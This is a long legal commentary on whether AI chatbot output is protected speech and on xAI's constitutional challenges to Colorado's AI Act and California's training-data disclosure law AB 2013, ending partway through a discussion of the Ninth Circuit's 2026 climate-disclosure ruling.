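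Delaware judge Meghan Adams took a similar approach in July 2026. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleged that Google's Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault. Adams let the suit proceed under ordinary defamation precedents and left what she called "novel issues" for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

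The following month a federal judge in California refused to block a state law restricting personalized social media feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judge regarded such feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as speech. The ruling concerned selecting posts written by people, so it does not decide whether text written by a model is speech.

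A court may answer the question more directly in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in its defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Whose speech it might be

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) make the standard case for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They agree that an AI program has no rights of its own, but argue that people do, and that the program's output may be the developer's speech, speech that users have a right to hear, or a tool for users' own speech. Critics reply that the output may be no one's speech. Which theory applies matters because each covers different outputs.

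#### The developer's speech

Volokh and colleagues suggest that an AI developer acts somewhat like a newspaper publisher, which hires reporters and sets their working rules without writing the articles. The developer selects training data and then adjusts the model with human feedback until it gives the kind of answers the company wants. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, relies on the same choices and also on the guardrails that developers build around their models.

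Volokh and colleagues are unsure about this theory because it may protect too much. A company also influences its speech by hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those decisions. Developers also do not write the answers or, in most cases, see them.

Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig centers his objection on that last point. In his essay *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, he argues that courts should not treat an algorithm's words as the speech of the people who built it when no individual programmed the substance of those words in advance. Another scholar, Dan Burk, compares AI output to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, in which people find meaning that nobody put there. The comparison seems weak to Volokh and colleagues, since developers design models to produce content that people understand and train them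 to favor some kinds of content over others.

The Supreme Court came close to this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank their users' posts. The Court sent both cases back for the wider examination that facial challenges require. In guidance on the speech issue, Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards. She added in a footnote that the Court was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online and apply no content standards of their own.

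Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that if a platform's staff design an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to say. She was less sure that any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out what is hateful. Justice Alito, writing for three justices who agreed only with the result, noted that even the people who create AI systems often do not understand why the systems decide as they do, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones.

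None of the justices answered these questions. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's second example. Goldman objected that a lone concurrence is not law and gave her little support.

*Moody* can help either side in a dispute about chatbots. A developer that trains its model not to take sides on abortion has made an editorial choice much like a newspaper's, but it has made no comparable choice about a particular sentence the model writes to a teenager. The theory is therefore strongest for policies that a developer writes down and trains its model to follow, and weakest for outputs the developer did not anticipate. It also favors companies that control their models closely, since they can point to more choices of their own.

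#### Speech that users have a right to hear

Volokh and colleagues consider readers' rights the strongest ground for protecting AI output. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before it would be delivered. The Court relied on the recipients' rights because the senders included foreign governments, which may have had no First Amendment rights. Similarly, a state cannot stop people from reading Aristotle, even though he has no constitutional rights. On this view, a law against AI output that criticizes the government would violate readers' rights even if the output were no one's speech.

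The scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik answer that the right to listen covers only communications that humans create. Lessig points to a ruling that upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain foreign citizens, although many Americans might have wanted to hear them. Volokh and colleagues attribute that ruling to the special rules for foreigners' participation in elections.

A more practical objection is that the right could block almost any regulation of a product that produces words. Dobson Santiago, who supports the theory, acknowledges this danger and would limit the right to output that communicates ideas or information to people, leaving states free to regulate how a system works. The facts of *Garcia* are also awkward for the theory, because the listener was a boy allegedly addicted to what he received. Even Goldman, who thinks the ruling was wrong, is uneasy about celebrating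 a right to receive in those circumstances.

#### A tool for the user's own speech

Someone who asks a model to draft a letter to a newspaper, edits the draft and sends it in is clearly engaging in speech. Volokh and colleagues compare the model to a camera. Several appeals courts have protected the right to film police in public because people can later show the recording to others. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds an argument from *Citizens United*, the 2010 campaign finance case in which the Supreme Court protected corporate spending that amplifies speech. A person who uses a model to amplify a message could claim the same protection, though the claim becomes harder to make as the model acts more autonomously.

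The ruling for Christopher Kohls, who challenged California's restrictions on election deepfakes, fits this theory. Lyons (2025) writes in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* that the court recognized digitally altered content as a new issue but saw no reason to depart from established First Amendment principles. Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs wanted to publish the content as their own satire, so the court did not have to decide whether a machine was speaking. The theory gives Character.AI much less support, because a user who tells a chatbot about his day and reads its reply has not made the reply his own.

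#### No one's speech

TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief in *Garcia* arguing that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. The clinic also relied on copyright law, which does not protect works without a human author.

The copyright comparison is of limited help because copyright requires an author who can own the work, whereas the First Amendment limits what the government may suppress, whoever owns it. No state could ban Shakespeare's plays, for example, even though nobody holds the copyright in them. The argument from intent is stronger, but a blanket denial of protection is still hard to accept. If AI output is no one's speech and listeners have no claim to it either, a state could order every chatbot to praise the governor without violating the Free Speech Clause. The listeners' theory avoids this result and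 does not require a court to decide what goes on inside a model.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, sets rules for AI developers in advance. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), developers of "high-risk" AI systems and the businesses that use them must take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. They must also disclose information, keep documentation and assess the systems' impact.

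A system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, an important decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job, a loan or a home. Algorithmic discrimination covers unlawful differences in how a system treats groups and in how its results affect them. A developer could therefore have to correct a system that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. It argues that developing a model is itself expressive (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). On this argument, a duty to prevent unequal results would force xAI to change how it trains Grok and what Grok answers. The complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes, describes the law as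 both suppressing speech Colorado dislikes and compelling speech it prefers.

Colorado's natural answer is that the law governs decisions about people. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech. Grok's ranking of 500 job applications would likewise be part of a hiring decision. If a state may bar a manager from discriminating, it can presumably also bar the manager from using software that discriminates.

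xAI's best precedent is probably another Colorado case, *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). The Supreme Court held that the state could not use its antidiscrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. But Colorado had agreed in that case that the websites were expressive and that they would express the designer's own message. xAI would have to prove both things about Grok, which leads back to the theory of output as the developer's speech and its weaknesses.

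Much may depend on how far the law reaches, and its limits help Colorado. When someone asks Grok whether affirmative action is fair, the answer is usually not a factor in anyone's job application. The statute also exempts chatbots that answer questions, if their terms of use prohibit discriminatory or harmful content and they are not a substantial factor in an important decision. xAI can reply that the same weights both rank applicants and discuss politics, so training that changes the rankings may also change the political answers. It can also object that the exemption depends on a content policy that the state prefers. A court would need technical evidence on xAI's first argument, especially on whether a developer can correct the rankings with a separate filter, without changing the model.

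xAI also claims that Colorado's AI Act burdens its users' speech, regulates businesses outside the state, burdens interstate commerce, uses unconstitutionally vague terms and denies equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

The Justice Department filed its equal protection complaint two weeks later, and the court accepted it. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) connects the filing with a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force for AI litigation. The Equal Protection Clause restricts laws that treat people differently by race or sex. Colorado's definition of discrimination is an obvious target because it excludes the use of AI to widen an applicant or customer pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A court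 could rule against the law on this ground without deciding anything about AI and speech.

Enforcement was paused before any judge ruled on either argument. HR Dive reported that under the court's order, xAI would file an amended complaint or a motion for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado either adopted rules to implement the law or passed legislation to change it. A new law would give xAI a different text to challenge and might remove the duties that prompted the suit.

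### What governments could regulate if outputs are speech

If a model's outputs are protected speech, a rule about their content would normally face strict scrutiny. *Unsettled Law* (2024) gives the example of a ban on generative AI that disparages ethnic groups. Such a ban might well fail, because the First Amendment protects most offensive speech by people.

Some outputs would remain punishable for their content. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect when people produce them either. A legislature that relies on these exceptions must stay within them. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes real people appear naked in images. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, condemns such apps but considers the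 ban far too broad to be constitutional.

Rules about what a system does are easier to defend. An AI agent's commands to a bank's computers may consist of words, but they resemble the trading signals in *Vartuli*, which the Second Circuit refused to treat as speech. The same model could produce both protected essays and unprotected commands. The table shows how courts would probably treat several kinds of rules.

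| Rule | Likely treatment if outputs are speech |
|---|---|
| A chatbot may not criticize public officials | Strict scrutiny, which the rule would almost certainly fail |
| A developer must pay for false, damaging statements about a real person | Ordinary defamation law, including proof that the developer was at fault |
| A chatbot must tell users that it is a machine | *Zauderer* review if the court sees a factual commercial disclosure; otherwise a stricter test |
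| A developer must test its model for security flaws | A rule about conduct, with lenient or intermediate review |
| A developer must protect its model's weights from theft | A rule about conduct, with lenient or intermediate review |
| An agent may not move money without its owner's approval | A rule about conduct, with lenient or intermediate review |

The duty to identify a chatbot as a machine has support even from defenders of AI speech. Volokh and colleagues suggest that some disclosure rules may be constitutional because the speech right exists to benefit listeners, and disclosure gives them more information. A testing duty is harder to defend if it also requires the developer to change particular answers.

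Companion chatbots are the most difficult case because their design and words are hard to separate. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, as Dobson Santiago observes, but a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate language is dangerous because of what it says. A limit on daily use would mostly regulate design, while a ban on telling a minor "I love you" would regulate speech, even if the legislature called it a safety standard.

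Goldman rejects the distinction. He argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that the First Amendment prevents governments from requiring online age checks. The Supreme Court weakened the second argument a month after Conway's ruling, when it applied intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) and upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages. The decision concerned sexual material that states may already keep from children, so it would help a state defend age checks for sexual chatbots. A state would need a further argument to require them for every chatbot, because minors have a right to read most of what chatbots write.

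## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. xAI's challenge to it therefore concerns what a developer must say about its model, unlike the suits over Character.AI and Colorado's law, which concern what a model writes. Governments can usually compel facts about a product more easily than they can control other speech, but xAI argues that the law violates its right to stay silent, takes its trade secrets and is too vague to follow. Its suit is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court, according to Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*.

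### What the law asks for

AB 2013 applies whether or not a developer charges for its system. The "high-level summary" of datasets that the developer must post on its own website has to cover twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- Contents: the types of data, the number of data points (a range will do), and whether the datasets contain personal information, aggregate consumer information or material under copyright, trademark or patent.
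- Use: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data, which a program generates.
- Dates: when the developer collected the data, whether it is still collecting, and when it first used each dataset.

The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and applies again whenever a developer substantially changes a system, for example by retraining it. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and defense or national security systems available only to a federal entity. It has no general exception for small companies or for models whose weights anyone can download.

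The law does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. The summary might name a dataset and a collection period for her to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

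AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own. The attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). The attorney general had issued no guidance on AB 2013 by January 2026.

Companies have therefore chosen their own level of detail. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI has also posted a disclosure, which Popular AI reports names similarly broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. If California accepts that disclosure, xAI will have complied without revealing much. A demand for more detail could lead to an enforcement action, but it would also give xAI a much clearer injury to show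 a judge.

### The case so far

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction, saying that enforcement would "gut the AI industry," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. He found that xAI had standing to sue but had not shown that it was likely to win on speech, trade secrets or vagueness, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) summarizes the order.

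xAI appealed that month, and Bernal paused his own proceedings to wait for the result. A Ninth Circuit panel heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. AB 2013 stays in force in the meantime. The panel is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so the company could lose the appeal and still win later with better evidence. But a published opinion on which speech test applies would bind federal trial courts in California and eight other western states.

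### Why Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech

AB 2013 is content-based because it requires developers to write about particular subjects. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that, under Ninth Circuit precedent, courts apply strict scrutiny by default to a duty to disclose information directly to the public, unless the speech is commercial. Judge Bernal therefore had to decide first whether a dataset summary is commercial speech.

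Traditionally, commercial speech is speech that only proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement with a price, and a dataset summary does not propose one. Bernal relied on a broader definition, which the Ninth Circuit had used in 2025 to uphold an Oregon law on drug prices. Under that definition, a compelled statement can be commercial if it informs people about a transaction they might make. Someone choosing between Grok and a rival model is a possible customer, and Bernal wrote that such a person may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions, and that this is not a political matter.

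xAI argued that the law did have a political aim. It pointed to a passage in the bill's legislative record about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases," and said that California was trying to influence what models say by targeting what goes into them. Bernal noted that the passage came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and appeared nowhere in the statute. The law does not ask developers to report on bias. Some people may use the summaries to avoid models whose data they think politically slanted, but Bernal thought consumers were entitled to do that. This also helped distinguish *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked reports that would have made social media companies discuss how they handled categories such as hate speech.

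### NIFLA and the reach of Zauderer

Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, so he had to choose between two tests, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. *Zauderer* would have been much easier for California to meet. It requires disclosures to be factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and Bernal wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that the summaries were. He applied *Central Hudson* anyway, because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He noted that the Court had used *Central Hudson* in a case about advertisements that were not inherently misleading, and he thought AB 2013 was "even further afield" from the setting in which *Zauderer* arose.

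Before 2018 he would have had less reason to hesitate, because courts usually applied *Zauderer* to factual disclosures by businesses. *NIFLA v. Becerra* made that practice less certain. The case concerned notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and unlicensed centers had to disclose that they were unlicensed.

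The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the first notice, because it described the state's services rather than the clinic's and because abortion is a controversial topic. The second notice failed even under *Zauderer*, because California had not shown that the notice addressed a real problem and because its wording could drown out a center's own message. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

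In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court did not explain whether a plain fact becomes controversial when it touches a controversial subject, or settle whether *Zauderer* applies when the state is not preventing deception. The Court did say it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. California needs the exception for product disclosures, but xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed at the Supreme Court in the Oregon case, acknowledges only the exception for warnings.

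The Ninth Circuit addressed both questions in three cases about product warnings. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the city required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court applied *Zauderer* even though the city was not correcting any deception, and let the ordinance stand. The statement was literally true, and although people disagreed about how dangerous the radiation was, the court did not think the statement forced shops to take sides in a heated political controversy.

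The other two cases concerned Proposition 65, which requires businesses in California to warn about chemicals the state lists as causing cancer. One case involved acrylamide, which forms in starchy foods when they are fried or baked. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warning on food, because scientists disagreed about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in humans. The other involved glyphosate, a weedkiller that the World Health Organization's cancer agency considers a probable carcinogen, though the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagree. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that the glyphosate warning was too controversial for review under *Zauderer* and also failed *Central Hudson*.

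Sokhansanj and Arnold see an unstated pattern in rulings like these, with judges more suspicious of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. The phone case does not fit perfectly, since Berkeley's notice was a kind of safety warning. But the pattern favors AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose how they built their products, not to call them dangerous.

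In the cancer cases the state also supplied or dictated the message. A developer writes its own summary under AB 2013 and can add any explanation it likes, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) notes in a brief supporting California. The group also says xAI has dropped its argument on appeal that the summaries are controversial or not factual.

xAI still argues that *Zauderer* covers only corrections to misleading advertising. The Supreme Court might accept that argument, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it in the phone case. Bernal's reason for passing over *Zauderer* is hard to reconcile with the same decision, which binds trial judges in California. The appeals court could therefore agree with his result and use an easier test to reach it.

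### A possibility of winning

Under *Central Hudson*, California's law had to directly advance a substantial state interest and compel no more than necessary. In its complaint, quoted by the National Law Review, xAI says consumers are "far more interested" in how a product performs than in technical details about its data. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information.

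However, the judge did not rule that California's interest was strong enough. Courts have doubted that a state may compel speech just because consumers are curious. The best-known example is a 1996 case about a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont claimed only that people wanted to know, not that the milk was unhealthy, and the Second Circuit found that insufficient.

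Bernal accepted that curiosity alone is generally a weak interest, but thought the litigation might show that California had better reasons. He thought it might also show that high-level summaries help few people choose a model, or that the state could inform consumers with a narrower law. He therefore saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but did not find a win likely enough to justify an injunction.

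This may be the weakest step in his ruling. The government must justify a burden on speech at trial, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whichever side bears the burden of proof at trial also bears it at the preliminary injunction stage. If nobody yet knows whether a narrower law would work as well, that uncertainty should arguably count against California.

If the law allows general summaries, it burdens developers less but also tells consumers less. If a page as broad as OpenAI's is enough, California will struggle to show that the summaries help consumers choose between models. Requiring more detail would make that easier to show, but it would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim.

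### The arguments on appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom," Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The company wants strict scrutiny. Its main argument is that dataset summaries propose no transaction and so are not commercial speech. xAI also argues that it has no economic motive to publish them and would rather stay silent.

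Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology objects that the argument about motive would also exclude disclosures that courts commonly treat as commercial speech. Drug makers do not want to advertise dangerous interactions, and food companies would often prefer not to mention saturated fat. The group also accuses xAI of quoting selectively. xAI says the Supreme Court has "defined" commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, but the sentence it cites reads "usually defined."

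A larger obstacle for xAI is the Oregon case, *PhRMA v. Stolfi*. A three-judge panel normally cannot overrule an earlier panel, so xAI has to show that AB 2013 differs from Oregon's law. It argues that Oregon's law makes drug companies report to a state agency, while AB 2013 makes developers address the public. This difference matters because requiring companies to speak to the public usually raises more serious First Amendment concerns than requiring them to file a form. But Oregon publishes much of what it receives, which narrows the difference.

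xAI also compares AB 2013 to the law in *X Corp.* Most of the twelve topics do not support the comparison, because the size of a dataset expresses no opinion. Two of them ask for reasons: how the data serve the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned or changed them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true when they remove duplicates. A developer that filtered out what it considered propaganda would have to explain a more contested decision. These two topics are xAI's best target, and a court could block them without blocking the other ten.

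California's brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state argues that they help people compare systems and see where a system's biases or limitations might come from. The mention of bias may slightly help xAI, which says the law is really about bias. But asking about bias is not always political, since a medical model trained mostly on records from men would also be biased.

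The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, supports California. It argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about products, because such laws serve listeners, whom the First Amendment also protects. CAIDP, an AI policy group, adds that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so unless it discloses its data practices. AB 2013's question about data cleaning might lead developers to disclose this, although a high-level answer could easily omit it.

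Popular AI reports that at the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI had raised the same issue in its Supreme Court brief, arguing that if a state may compel disclosure of any information that could affect a purchase, it could make Apple report whether its suppliers obey labor laws or make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' hours.

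Existing cases set some limits on compelled disclosure. *X Corp.* protects a company's opinions on contested subjects, and *Zauderer* rules out undue burdens. A court could also require that the disclosed information describe the product itself. That test would exclude the bankers' hours but allow AB 2013, because training data shape what a model can do. It would not settle xAI's main concern, which is how much detail a state may demand about a product's design.

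Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could also endanger the frontier safety laws in California and New York. Nine days before the argument in xAI's case, the Ninth Circuit let California require some climate disclosures and temporarily blocked others, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

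The Supreme Court could change the rules before or after the panel decides. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, has asked it to review the Oregon ruling, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. One question is whether a state can satisfy intermediate scrutiny just by aiming to correct "information asymmetries" about a product (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*). On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views. They do this for only about a dozen petitions a term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). If they take the case and narrow the definition of commercial speech, Bernal's first step would fail and AB 2013 could face strict scrutiny.

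### Trade secrets as property

xAI's second claim is that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. To qualify as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others do not know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. xAI says the sources, sizes and types of its datasets meet this definition. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, and only approved people know where it stores the data, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In its reply brief, xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

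The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data in order to register its pesticides, and objected when Congress let the agency disclose the data. The Supreme Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them, and the answer depended on the date:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
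|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An explicit guarantee for data marked as trade secrets | Disclosure could be a taking |
| After September 1978 | Clear notice that the agency could disclose the data | No taking |

Companies have also won without an explicit promise of secrecy. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit held that this was a taking and blocked the requirement. One judge, Bruce Selya, would have gone further and treated any forced disclosure of a trade secret as an automatic ("per se") taking, because a trade secret's whole value is its secrecy.

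*Reilly* is awkward for people who call AB 2013 an ingredient label, because the tobacco companies won that case, which was about ingredient lists. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology notes that xAI also compared training data to ingredients when it argued its trade-secret claim before Bernal. The comparison helps xAI's property claim but hurts its speech claim, since courts usually treat ingredient labels as commercial speech. AB 2013 also asks for much less than Massachusetts did. Massachusetts wanted each brand's ingredients listed in order of quantity, which is close to a recipe and reveals more than a phrase like "public internet data."

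The Ninth Circuit was less sympathetic to trade secrets in *Stolfi*. Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain price increases, including the financial and nonfinancial factors behind them. The state can publish the reports online, but it may publish trade secrets only if it considers disclosure in the public interest, according to PYMNTS. In August 2025 a divided panel upheld the law against First and Fifth Amendment challenges (Konnath 2025, *Split 9th Circ. Upholds Oregon Pharmaceutical Reporting Law*).

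The panel applied the Supreme Court's usual test for regulations that reduce the value of property, rather than treating disclosure as a per se taking. That test weighs the regulation's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The panel thought drug companies should have expected rules like Oregon's because their industry is heavily regulated.

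xAI objects that pesticide makers had also worked under heavy regulation for decades, and that *Monsanto* still recognized a taking. This is a fair criticism of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. But Monsanto won only for the years in which the government had promised secrecy, and California never promised xAI anything of the kind.

xAI's claim failed at an earlier step. Bernal accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but said xAI had not shown that its datasets or its methods of processing them were especially sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. He criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI could try to repair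 this by giving the judge a confidential description of a particular dataset and showing what a rival would gain from learning about it. It would also need to explain why AB 2013 requires that fact when OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries that apparently do not reveal anything comparable.

If xAI identifies a real secret, it will matter whether the company could have expected the disclosure rule when it collected its data. AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but covers systems released since 2022. xAI, founded in 2023, could argue that it had no reason to expect such a rule when it collected its early data. California argued in the trial court that companies working on a new technology should expect more regulation. That argument extends *Stolfi* well beyond its facts, because states had regulated drug companies for decades but had hardly begun to regulate generative AI.

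For data collected after September 2024, California can cite the last part of *Monsanto*, since xAI knew about the law and chose to keep offering Grok in the state. xAI can respond with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, in which the Supreme Court said that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. A court would have to decide whether offering a chatbot is such a benefit, like selling pesticides in *Monsanto*, or ordinary commerce, like selling raisins.

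Even a good takings claim might not stop the law. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block disclosure because the company could sue for compensation afterward. California could argue that xAI should do the same. The First Circuit did block the Massachusetts law, but a judge who followed *Monsanto* closely might leave AB 2013 in force.

### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech, because people unsure of the rules may say less than the law allows or, in this case, disclose more than it requires.

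xAI objected first to the phrase "high-level summary." Bernal conceded that it was "not the picture of clarity standing alone," but thought that the list of topics made it clear enough. xAI also complained that the statute does not define "dataset" or "data point." Bernal observed that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that the industry found the term ambiguous.

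The company's better argument was that the list is open-ended. A summary must include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, so a developer could cover all twelve and still not know whether it had done enough. Bernal replied that the Ninth Circuit has upheld laws that listed no factors, so a partial list was probably sufficient. That only partly answers the objection, because the statute does not specify how much a developer must write about each topic, and the attorney general could later call a short answer inadequate. Official guidance that accepted summaries like those already posted would remove most of this uncertainty.

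The law refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to datasets used in its "development," and Bernal left open which word controls. The answer determines whether a company must disclose a dataset that it tested in an early experiment but did not use to train the final model. Before deciding, Bernal wanted evidence about what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the two terms.

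## The 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosures

On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that require large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and the risks they face from climate change. The judges explained in detail when a state may make a company report on itself. The case does not concern AI, but their legal reasoning ordinarily binds other Ninth Circuit panels, including the one deciding xAI's appeal over training data.

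The judges let California require companies to report their own emissions. They held that the state probably could not require reports on climate risk, or on the emissions of suppliers and customers.

### Two rulings from 2024

The climate ruling builds on two opinions that Judge Milan Smith wrote within three weeks of each other in 2024. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned the confidential risk reports that California's children's online safety law required. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a business had to assess whether the service's design could expose them to harmful content or harm them in other ways, and plan how to reduce any risks it found.

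Smith applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies form an opinion about which lawful content might harm children, and act on that opinion. In his view, this turned businesses into censors for the state. California could have protected children without compelling anyone to speak, for instance by encouraging companies to offer content filters or by educating parents.

He was troubled that companies had to report the risk of children seeing speech the state disfavored. He wrote that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might raise no constitutional problem.

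In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith considered California's requirement that large social media platforms report twice a year on their policies for categories such as hate speech, and on how many posts they had acted against in each category. The attorney general would publish the reports.

California defended the law as a transparency measure. Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" He thought a platform's terms of service, which are rules that users accept when they sign up, were a different kind of speech from the company's opinions about those rules, such as where hate speech begins. The state could have required platforms to disclose whether they moderate a category without making them define it, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce those reporting duties.

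Both cases involved opinions about other people's speech. They left open how courts should treat a report on something physical, such as tons of carbon dioxide.

### The climate laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both climate laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

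SB 253 uses a standard division of emissions into three "scopes." The table applies both laws to an imaginary chain of bakeries.

| Duty | What it covers | Example for a bakery chain | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Emissions from sources the company owns or controls | Gas ovens and delivery vans | California may enforce it for now |
| Scope 2 | Emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling the company buys | Power for the shops | California may enforce it for now |
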